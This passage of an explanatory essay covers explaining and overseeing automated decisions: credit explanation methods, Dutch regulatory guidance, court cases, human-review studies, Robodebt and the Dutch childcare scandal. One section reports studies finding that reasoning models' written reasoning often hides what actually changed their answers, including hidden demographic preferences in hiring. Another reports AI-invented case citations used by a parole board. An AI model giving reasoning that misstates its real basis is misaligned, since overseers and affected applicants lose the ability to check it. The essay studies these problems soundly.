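The lender can switch the two inputs in only two orders. High card use lowers the score by 10 points if switched first and 30 if switched second, so its Shapley value, the average, is −20. The late payment lowers the score by 30 or 50 points, so its value is −40. Together they account for the 60-point gap between the applicant and the reference. Ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million orders, so software such as SHAP uses shortcuts or sampling. Another tool, LIME, makes many small changes to the applicant's record, runs the model on each version, and fits a simple formula to the results.

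A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change that would have led to approval. The lender searches for the record closest to the applicant's own that scores at least 600. In this case, lower card use adds 30 points and brings the score to 602. If the applicant has borrowed 85% of a $5,000 card limit, and the model counts anything under 50% as low, they would need to repay just over $1,750.

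### True reasons that don't help

Paying off the card would raise the applicant's score to 602, which is enough for approval. The Shapley value of −20 for card use might suggest a rise to only 592, which is still too low. Both calculations are correct, but a Shapley value divides up the gap between two people's scores, while a counterfactual describes what would happen if one person changed. A lender that sends out Shapley values as advice could therefore discourage people who would be approved after a single repayment.

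Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and most had seen different methods explain the same prediction differently. They had no agreed way to choose between the explanations. Shapley values can also depend on records that make no sense. If the software changes one input at a time, it may score an imaginary person with two years of credit history and a late payment from five years ago. The model was not trained on anyone like that, so its score may mean very little.

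Accurate explanations can still be unhelpful to readers. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) used current methods to explain a credit decision to legal experts. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought that important information was missing.

A lender may truthfully give "length of credit history" as the reason for a refusal, but the applicant can do nothing about it except wait. Advice to repay $1,750 is of little use to an applicant who doesn't have the money. An applicant who does follow the advice may still be refused if the lender has since changed its model or raised its threshold. A lender could solve this last problem by promising to honour its advice for six months.

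To contest a decision, a person may need to know about factors they can't change. In a Finnish case described in PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a man asked why a lender had automatically refused him. He learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. He couldn't do much about either fact, but they revealed possible discrimination. If the explanation had covered only changes he could make himself, he might never have found out.

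### Can a language model explain itself?

A lender that asks a language model why it recommended refusing a loan will get a fluent answer, but the answer may not describe what produced the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

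Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in more realistic hiring tests. The models favoured Black and female candidates, but their written reasoning gave no sign of it. An employer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the process was fair. Newer models' reasoning may be more reliable, but a lender can't establish that by asking the models.

The Dutch regulator takes a strict view of language models in the draft guidance it published in April 2026. It sorts models by how easily people can explain them:

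- **Readable.** A short list of rules, a small decision tree or a small regression.
- **Explainable with help.** A large decision tree or a regression with many variables, along with some neural networks. An organisation may need Shapley values or counterfactuals to explain these, and may have to add further information.
- **Opaque.** Models whose inputs and outputs are related in ways that no current technique can adequately explain.

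According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026), organisations that use opaque models for solely automated decisions are unlikely to meet their duty to explain those decisions. PPC Land reports that the regulator also rejects a language model's own account of its answer as an explanation. In its example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then adds that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but doesn't show how the model produced it.

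Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes the draft's two-layer format for explanations: a short summary with the decision, the most relevant data and the person's rights, then a more detailed personal explanation for those who want it. Organisations should avoid words like "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found too unclear. The regulator planned to publish the final version later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

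Mondaq calls the Dutch position on language models one of the strictest so far, but argues that the laws generally don't demand a perfect technical account and that a company can still explain what data it used, which policies and controls applied, and how it tested the model. This is correct, but those explanations don't tell a refused applicant why they were refused. The CJEU requires the company to explain how it used that person's data to reach the result.

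A lender can test how a model behaves without understanding its internal workings. It can change the applicant's income, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. Because language models also react to irrelevant changes in wording, the lender would have to repeat each test many times. Even then, it would learn only about the changes it tried. Until regulators accept such tests, the safer design is to have the language model extract facts from the documents and a readable model calculate the score. The applicant can then check the facts and the points given for them.

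### Trade secrets

Developers often refuse to disclose a model because competitors could copy it. The best-known American case on this is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge who had referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this was unfair because the developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighted the inputs, so he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy.

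The court ruled against him. It reasoned that he had seen the scores and could check the information behind them, which came from his own answers and public records. It also held that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must have independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must now include warnings to judges, including that the method is secret and that the scores are based on data about groups. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

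A defendant who checks the inputs to a score can find a conviction that belongs to someone else, but not a badly chosen weight or a programming error, which would affect thousands of other defendants as well. A warning isn't much help to the judge either, because it gives a reason to doubt the score but no way to tell whether it is wrong in this case.

The CJEU found a better compromise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. The compromise lets someone independent check whether the explanation is true, while the developer keeps its secret from competitors. It depends on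 regulators and courts having the expertise to check explanations, and on people being willing to persist. The CJEU ruled in CK's case more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in her favour.

Lenders also worry that people will manipulate a score once they know how it works. This is a weak reason to hide an input such as late payments, because people improve that input by paying on time. It is a better reason to withhold details of fraud checks. Under the Dutch draft, a company that faces a concrete risk of manipulation may limit its explanation but not refuse to give one, and it must say that it has limited the explanation and why.

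### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on opaque models. An explanation produced afterwards is a simplified copy of the model. Some people will get false explanations unless the copy always matches the model, in which case a lender could use the copy instead. A small decision tree is its own explanation because the lender can trace each step from the applicant's income and credit history to the result, as Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* points out.

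Rudin also argued that simple models often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of a few meaningful facts about each person. Dressel and Farid found that a formula using only age and number of earlier convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. When the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 to explain opaque credit models, Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

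Spain's prison formula shows that a model can be readable without being good. But journalists could discover how it treats foreigners because they could work through the calculation.

The accuracy argument for complex models is strongest for scans, letters and long case files, where no short formula comes close to the best models. It also has some force in lending. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compared ways of regulating credit models and found that complex models, checked with tools aimed at a specific concern such as racial disparities, did better than simple transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator. A small gain can matter at scale. If a better model reduces defaults from 5.0% to 4.8%, a bank that makes 100,000 loans a year avoids 200 defaults, and some of those borrowers avoid serious debt.

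The accuracy gained from an opaque model benefits the bank and borrowers in general, while a poor explanation harms the applicants the bank refuses. A bank should therefore have to build the best readable model it can and measure how much accuracy it would lose by using that model. If the loss is negligible, as it seems to be for many scores based on a few dozen facts, the bank has little reason to use an opaque model. If the loss is large, the bank should at least have to show that the explanations it sends match what the opaque model does when the applicant's facts change.

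## Human review

Many people would rather have a person than a computer make an important decision about them. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* gave each of 777 Americans one of four hypothetical cases and asked how acceptable it would be for an employee, or for software, to assess the risk. The table gives the share who found each acceptable.

| Decision | Employee | Software |
|---|---|---|
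| Job application | 76% | 44% |
| Mortgage | 73% | 46% |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 46% | 33% |

The preference for a human was statistically significant in every case except insurance. Participants often mentioned people with little on record, such as immigrants and gig workers without a long credit history. They also worried that an employee might be prejudiced, in a bad mood or under pressure to meet a quota. In the prison case, fewer than half of participants found even a human assessment acceptable. The survey didn't cover the arrangement that most laws are written for, in which software recommends a decision and a person checks it.

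### What the law expects of a reviewer

California's privacy rules require a reviewer to understand the system's output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses are most tempted to neglect to consider other information, because doing so takes staff time on every file.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

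Britain's 2025 data act requires anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Under the data protection regulator's 2026 draft guidance, as under its older guidance, a person who routinely approves the output isn't meaningfully involved, and a reviewer needs the competence and authority to reach a different result.

These standards describe what a reviewer should know and be allowed to do. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or requires a deployer to show that its reviewers catch errors.

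### Judges with and without a score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and separated three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it. A tool that predicts well may not predict better than a judge, and one that does may still not improve the judge's decisions, for example because the judge ignores it.

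The first randomised trial in a real court covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, the point score described earlier, before deciding on bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed the results in 2023. When the judge could see the tool's recommendation, the judge's decisions matched it about 70% of the time, but seeing it made no significant difference to how often the judge was too harsh or too lenient. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

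A later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations on their own would have been worse than the judge's unaided decisions, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail too often. The judge therefore had little to gain by following the recommendations more closely.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) compared felony sentencing records in Virginia from before and after 2003, when the state introduced a risk score to help judges keep low-risk people out of prison. Judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the state did not get the gains in public safety it had hoped for, and judges used the scores less as the years passed.

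The Virginia judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways. They were lenient with young defendants, although youth raises the risk of reoffending. That may be reasonable, because a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk, and a judge may think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. The judges also treated Black defendants more harshly than recommended, which is much harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following every recommendation to keep someone out of prison would have shortened sentences and slightly increased reoffending. That estimate assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score.

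The study of bail by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) is more critical of judges. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare judges who had overridden the algorithm in similar cases. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Most of the overrides by the 90% were no better than random choices.

To find out why, the researchers went through the case reports and collected facts that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which says little about whether someone will misbehave before trial. So a person can add something useful to a score, but few of these judges did. Only about six of the 62 judges in the study were in the successful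 group, so it would be risky to draw firm conclusions from them about what makes a good reviewer.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing. One review they cite combined 22 observational studies and found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced a risk-scoring tool, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no evidence that judges rely too much on the scores, which they suggest should ease fears of automation bias.

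### Automation bias outside the courts

That reassurance doesn't extend far beyond judges. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct less than 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Even the most experienced would have done much better with no suggestion than with a wrong one if their unaided accuracy was anywhere near 80%.

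In a hiring study by Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. When the AI favoured candidates of one race, participants favoured the same race up to 90% of the time. An employer could truthfully have said that a person made every choice. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

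*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes two studies in which child welfare workers did better. Both took place at American hotlines, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In one, workers were less likely to follow the software when it displayed a mistaken score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In the other, the software alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation, and the workers reduced this to 9. Under Kentucky's bail reform, by contrast, judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

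These results don't fit a simple rule that people trust machines too much or too little. A plausible explanation is that judges and experienced hotline workers have their own methods, hear information the software doesn't have and face little pressure to agree with it. A clerk with a long queue and a tool that is usually right is in a very different position. Evidence that review works in one workplace is therefore only weak evidence that it works in another.

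### Two experiments on what reviewers see

The 2026 field experiment in college admissions tested whether staff were swayed by the particular score they happened to see. A selective American university built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on past decisions from slightly different years. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, staff saw the score from one model, chosen at random. They didn't know which model it came from and received no warning about how uncertain the scores were.

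The models disagreed on 73% of the applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher of the two scores raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers could rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. Because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, an increase of one point would still improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

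The result could also mean either that staff mostly ignored the score or that they used it but sensibly discounted small differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that staff noticed when a score was wrong. Conditions at the university were also unusually favourable. Staff were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters that contained much more information than a single number could, and no score triggered an automatic rejection.

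*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling reviewers about a model's bias makes their own decisions fairer. The researchers asked 48 Americans with no expertise to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on real Florida records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers measured the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates.

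| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy (points) | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Gap expected from chance alone (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. There is reason to doubt this, because luck alone would produce almost the same decline, as the separate calculation in the last row shows. A participant who is right 60% of the time regardless of race will still do better on one group than the other by luck, and the gap will be larger with four candidates per group than with 16. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but a repeat with equal numbers would be more convincing.

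The charts didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and participants found the system harder to use with them. The recommendations were designed to be right only half the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would treat an accurate tool. For now, a deployer shouldn't assume that showing reviewers a chart will correct biased recommendations.

### Loss of skill

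Even a good reviewer may get worse by relying on software. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use such a system. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers looked only at procedures without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. One explanation is that doctors who get used to highlighted spots search less carefully when nothing is highlighted.

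The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. The centres also performed 734 colonoscopies with AI in the second period, which brought the total to 1,382, far more than before. Busier doctors may have had less time for each examination. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their earlier rate without it. If the software helps, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed as well.

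The possibility that reviewers lose skill when they rely on AI matters for any law that depends on human review. A reviewer can meet every legal condition on the first day and be much less able to spot an error a year later, with the same training certificate and authority. A hospital could measure this by having doctors regularly work without AI and tracking their results. A lender could have staff decide a sample of applications before they see the AI's score. This takes time, and in medicine it may mean withholding a useful tool from some patients, so practice on old or simulated cases would be better where it is realistic enough.

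### Tasmania's parole board

A parole case in Tasmania, Australia, shows that human decision-makers can fail to check a machine's work even when there is no risk score. Sue Neill-Fraser served 13 years in prison for murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, on their yacht in 2009. She has always said she is innocent. The parole board released her in October 2022. In December 2024 it barred her from telling the media that she was innocent or wrongly convicted, and in 2025 it extended the ban to other public platforms and to statements made through other people.

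The Human Rights Law Centre challenged the condition in court. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that a document justifying the condition cited nonexistent legal cases, probably invented by an AI system. The parole board lifted the condition after the challenge, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on Susan Neill-Fraser, law centre says*. In September 2026, Justice Stephen Estcourt of the state's Supreme Court declared the condition invalid, finding that it was legally unreasonable and created uncertainty, and that the board had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness.

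Under any of the legal tests for human involvement, this would probably count as a human decision. The board members had full authority to reject the document, and checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes with a legal database. But according to Neill-Fraser's lawyer, the document contained a forceful argument for the condition, and a confident legal argument looks much the same whether its citations are real or not. Reviewers of language models' work therefore need to check sources, which is a different task from deciding whether a score seems too high.

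The state government has since commissioned the consulting firm KordaMentha to review the board. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the review will look for other cases in which the board received unreliable AI-generated material and examine how the board analyses the information it gets. It won't decide whether any individual broke a professional duty.

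South Africa's Labour Court handled a similar problem in a way other courts could copy. The chair of a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees had cited four cases. Mondaq's *Ghost Authorities* explains that two were fictitious and a third was seriously misdescribed. Nobody established whether AI had produced the errors, but the judge held that this made no difference. The judge reasoned that the chair had either relied blindly on AI or made the errors and failed to correct them when given the chance, and that either pointed to a failure to think independently about the law. Under this approach, the person affected doesn't have to prove which software a decision-maker used, which is usually impossible from outside.

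### Green's case against oversight rules

The researcher Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than having none. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. One of his two main arguments is that people can't do what these policies ask of them, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and explanations don't reliably help.

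Green's second argument is about what happens when governments assume that oversight works. An agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can answer objections by promising that a person will make the final decision, which makes the tool look acceptable without improving it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the employee who approved the output, even though that employee didn't choose the tool and may have had no realistic way to spot the mistake.

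Suppose a benefits office buys a fraud model that wrongly flags one honest claimant in five. The office lets caseworkers overrule any flag but assigns each of them 100 flagged files a day, which leaves less than five minutes per file in an eight-hour day. When a wrongly accused family loses its income, the record includes the caseworker's name but not the name of the manager who set the workload.

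Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before putting the algorithm into use. This is stricter than Article 14, under which a developer has to make oversight possible but nobody has to test whether the overseers succeed.

The argument about legitimacy is more persuasive. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad, since hotline workers caught mistaken scores and a few bail judges outperformed the algorithm. But those successes don't help an agency that has never measured its own reviewers. Removing the reviewers would still be a bad response to Green, because somebody has to deal with facts that no model has, such as a letter from an employer or a mistaken identity.

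### Conditions for a useful review

Defenders of human review can reply that it works under certain conditions, which a deployer can create and a regulator can check.

A deployer should find out how long a careful review takes, then hire enough reviewers for its caseload. Most instead divide the cases among the staff they already have. Software can record how long each file was open and which documents the reviewer opened. These records can't prove that a reviewer thought about a case, but they can show when there wasn't enough time to do so.

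**Independent information.** A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and its score will rarely have a good reason to disagree. The better bail judges used facts the algorithm lacked. In a trial at Georgia State University, about two-thirds of advisers' contacts with students appeared to draw on information the algorithm didn't have. Reviewers may also benefit from writing down their own view before they see the score, because this makes it harder to agree without thinking, but the score then can't save them time.

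**Recorded reasons.** Organisations often ask for reasons only when somebody departs from a recommendation, as Spanish prisons do with their risk score. This makes it easier for a busy employee to agree. Reviewers should have to give short, specific reasons whether they agree or disagree, and name at least one fact from the file. Stock phrases would defeat the purpose, as would reasons drafted by a language model, which can fluently justify even a wrong decision.

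**Measured overrides.** A very low override rate is a warning sign, but a higher rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each override 50 of the 1,000, so both have a 5% override rate, but the first is good at spotting errors and the second picks cases at random.

| | Skilled reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
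| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left after review | 70 | 140 |

Both reviewers override 5% of decisions, but the first reduces the number of errors by 30% and the second increases it by 40%. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the deployer should give it more weight, as it does when it sets a threshold.

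It is hard to tell which overrides were right, because a bank never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank can instead plant test cases with recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test their staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Managers would have to use the results to fix workloads and tools rather than to punish every miss, because reviewers who expect punishment may start overriding good recommendations to protect themselves.

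Effective human review is expensive, and for small decisions it may cost more than the errors it prevents. A deployer that can't afford it should stop claiming that a person decides. It can classify the decision as solely automated, accept the legal duties that follow, and spend its limited staff time on the people who object.

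## Appeals, compensation and enforcement

Reviewing only the decisions that people object to takes far less staff time than reviewing every decision. Suppose a bank refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applicants in a month, and 5% of those refused object. Spending an hour on each objection would take 150 hours, compared with 1,667 hours to spend ten minutes on every application. But the people who object aren't necessarily the ones the bank wrongly refused. Someone with a lawyer, or with confidence and free time, is more likely to appeal than someone who assumes the computer must be right.

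### What a refused applicant can demand

From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado who get a bad outcome from a covered system can ask the company how to see and correct their data, and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The Colorado General Assembly let people correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. If a landlord's software counted an eviction that belongs to someone with the same name, the applicant can have it removed. If the eviction is real but the software gives it far too much weight, the applicant can't correct the weighting and can only ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

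Colorado requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to look at the available primary evidence, and not to default to the system's output. However, companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review, the final rules make this depend on the possible harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that never hired reviewers could use the last factor as an excuse, but the rules partly close this loophole by requiring a company that refuses a review to support its refusal with specific evidence.

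California businesses can either let people opt out of an automated decision beforehand or let them appeal afterwards to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn it (National Law Review). Most businesses will probably prefer appeals, because an opt-out requires a second way of making the same decision. Zweifel-Keegan points out that a business needs to offer neither if it uses a tool solely to assess applicants' ability for a job or course, and the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no appeal, and has little means of finding out whether the tool works. Unlike Coloradans, though, Californians can ask to see the system's actual output and how the business used it.

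The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of their data (Council of the EU, 2023). The right therefore applies even if a clerk signs the refusal. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation, give their own point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive covers loans of up to €100,000 and many "buy now, pay later" services, but not mortgages (Calea Europeană, *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie*, 2026).

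The reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy, because the directive forbids lending to people who are unlikely to repay. A borrower who appeals will usually need new evidence, such as proof of a second income.

Borrowers in some countries may have to wait for this right, because governments first have to write the directive into national law. Ireland's regulations took effect on time, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). On 1 October the European Commission called on Cyprus and 15 other late member states to finish writing the directive into law, as Κωστάκη (2026) reported in *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας*. In Portugal, no draft law had appeared when ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo* (2026) warned that borrowers can't rely on the directive itself against a private lender.

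All these rights help one person at a time. They work much less well when a system makes the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people, as happened in Australia and the Netherlands.

### Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, reduces a person's payment according to what they earn in each fortnight. In 2015 the government began using tax records to find people who had under-reported their earnings. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used arithmetic and no machine learning:

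1. Software compared the income a person had reported to Centrelink with what employers had reported to the tax office, which was often a total for the whole year.
2. If the figures didn't match, Centrelink asked the person to explain. They often needed payslips from several years earlier.
3. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software spread the tax office's total evenly over the period, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.
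4. It recalculated their benefits on that assumption and demanded the difference. Centrelink sent some debts to private collectors and took others out of tax refunds.

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, has no work for the other half, and correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. The worker's earnings for the year total A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

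| Each fortnight on benefits | In reality | According to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the worker appears to owe A$5,850. The tax record and the worker's reports are both correct, and the whole debt comes from assuming that pay was steady. The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits move in and out of work.

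When approving a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Some people won their appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members ruled from March 2017 that averaging income didn't prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and they didn't bind the government in other cases. The government chose not to appeal and kept sending demands. An appeal might have led to a public ruling against the whole scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government dropped the debt before the court could rule. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after the first tribunal ruling, it conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato. A royal commission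 later found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method might need new legislation.

The government refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, or about A$260 per person before legal costs. In September 2025, after the royal commission revealed what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, about A$1,100 per person. These sums are small for people who spent years under threat from debt collectors. But without a group lawsuit, most would probably have got nothing beyond a refund, since few would hire a lawyer over a debt of a few thousand dollars.

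### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on correct and incorrect past applications to give new ones a risk score, and officials then examined the highest-scoring applications. The model raised the scores of applicants without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

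The Dutch tax authority had a legitimate reason to check whether a foreign applicant was living in the country lawfully, because lawful residence affects who can claim. But it didn't need nationality to estimate the risk of an error. The data protection authority ruled that using nationality for this purpose was discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. The tax authority had stopped using nationality in the model in 2018.

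The score only selected families for investigation. Most of the financial damage came from how the authority interpreted the law. If parents who had received €10,000 in a year couldn't prove that they had paid a €200 contribution, the authority could demand all of it back. It also refused many parents an affordable repayment plan because it had labelled them deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. Investigators found other families without the model, by targeting whole childminding agencies. A model that ignored nationality would have been fairer, but it would not have prevented much of this harm.

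Appeals failed because the courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, changed its position only in October 2019, about five years after some of the best-known families had lost their allowances. The tax authority also left documents out of the files it gave parents and the courts, which made its accusations hard to answer. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the judges, and the government resigned the following month.

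Nearly 70,000 parents have since applied for recognition as victims, and the government has accepted more than 40,000. Each accepted parent is entitled to at least €30,000, so these payments alone come to more than €1.2 billion. Official estimates for the whole recovery operation, including further damages, debt relief and administration, have passed €7 billion.

Australian appeals failed to help most people because the government treated each defeat as a single case. Dutch appeals failed because the highest court was wrong. A legislature could address the first problem by requiring an agency that loses on a general point either to take the case to a court that can settle the question or to apply the ruling to everyone affected. It could also make the agency stop collecting disputed debts in the meantime. That would delay the recovery of some genuine debts, but the agency could still collect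 those later, whereas a refund doesn't undo an eviction. Colorado's new appeal rights would not have helped in either affair, since they apparently don't cover government bodies.

### Who is liable

A fine punishes an organisation but doesn't compensate the people harmed. The Dutch fine against Uber, for example, would go to the state, and drivers have to claim lost income separately. People seeking compensation first need to know whom to sue, which is difficult when one company built the system and another used it.

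*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is testing whether job applicants can sue the developer of the software that employers use to screen them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet, whose maker plays no part in choosing whom to reject.

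In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but both matter because a case against the developer could expose an error that hundreds of employers share.

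Colorado's act divides responsibility more explicitly. In a discrimination case under existing state law, the court allocates fault between the developer and the deployer, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended, advertised or agreed. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026), which stops a large developer from using its standard contract to pass all the risk to small customers. But dividing fault can leave the applicant with less than the full award. If a court awards $100,000, finds the developer 60% at fault and the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $40,000, because the act itself doesn't make either company cover the other's share.

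Older laws can be enough to hold a lender responsible. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to Massachusetts, which had no special AI statute. The attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate of each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company never tested for such effects. She also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants without at least a green card and gave some people inaccurate reasons for refusal. The company did not admit breaking the law, but it agreed to test its models, keep records and report to the state.

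Australian consumer law can also make a company liable for how it designs a process. Mondaq's *When Systems Decide* describes a 2024 High Court case about a college that removed checks from its enrolment process. Students who were unsuitable, or didn't realise they had enrolled, then ran up large debts. The court didn't require proof that the college intended the harm. It found the college liable because the harm was foreseeable and the college had removed the safeguards. The same reasoning could apply to a lender that removes human review from an AI system it knows to be unreliable, although the case itself wasn't about AI.

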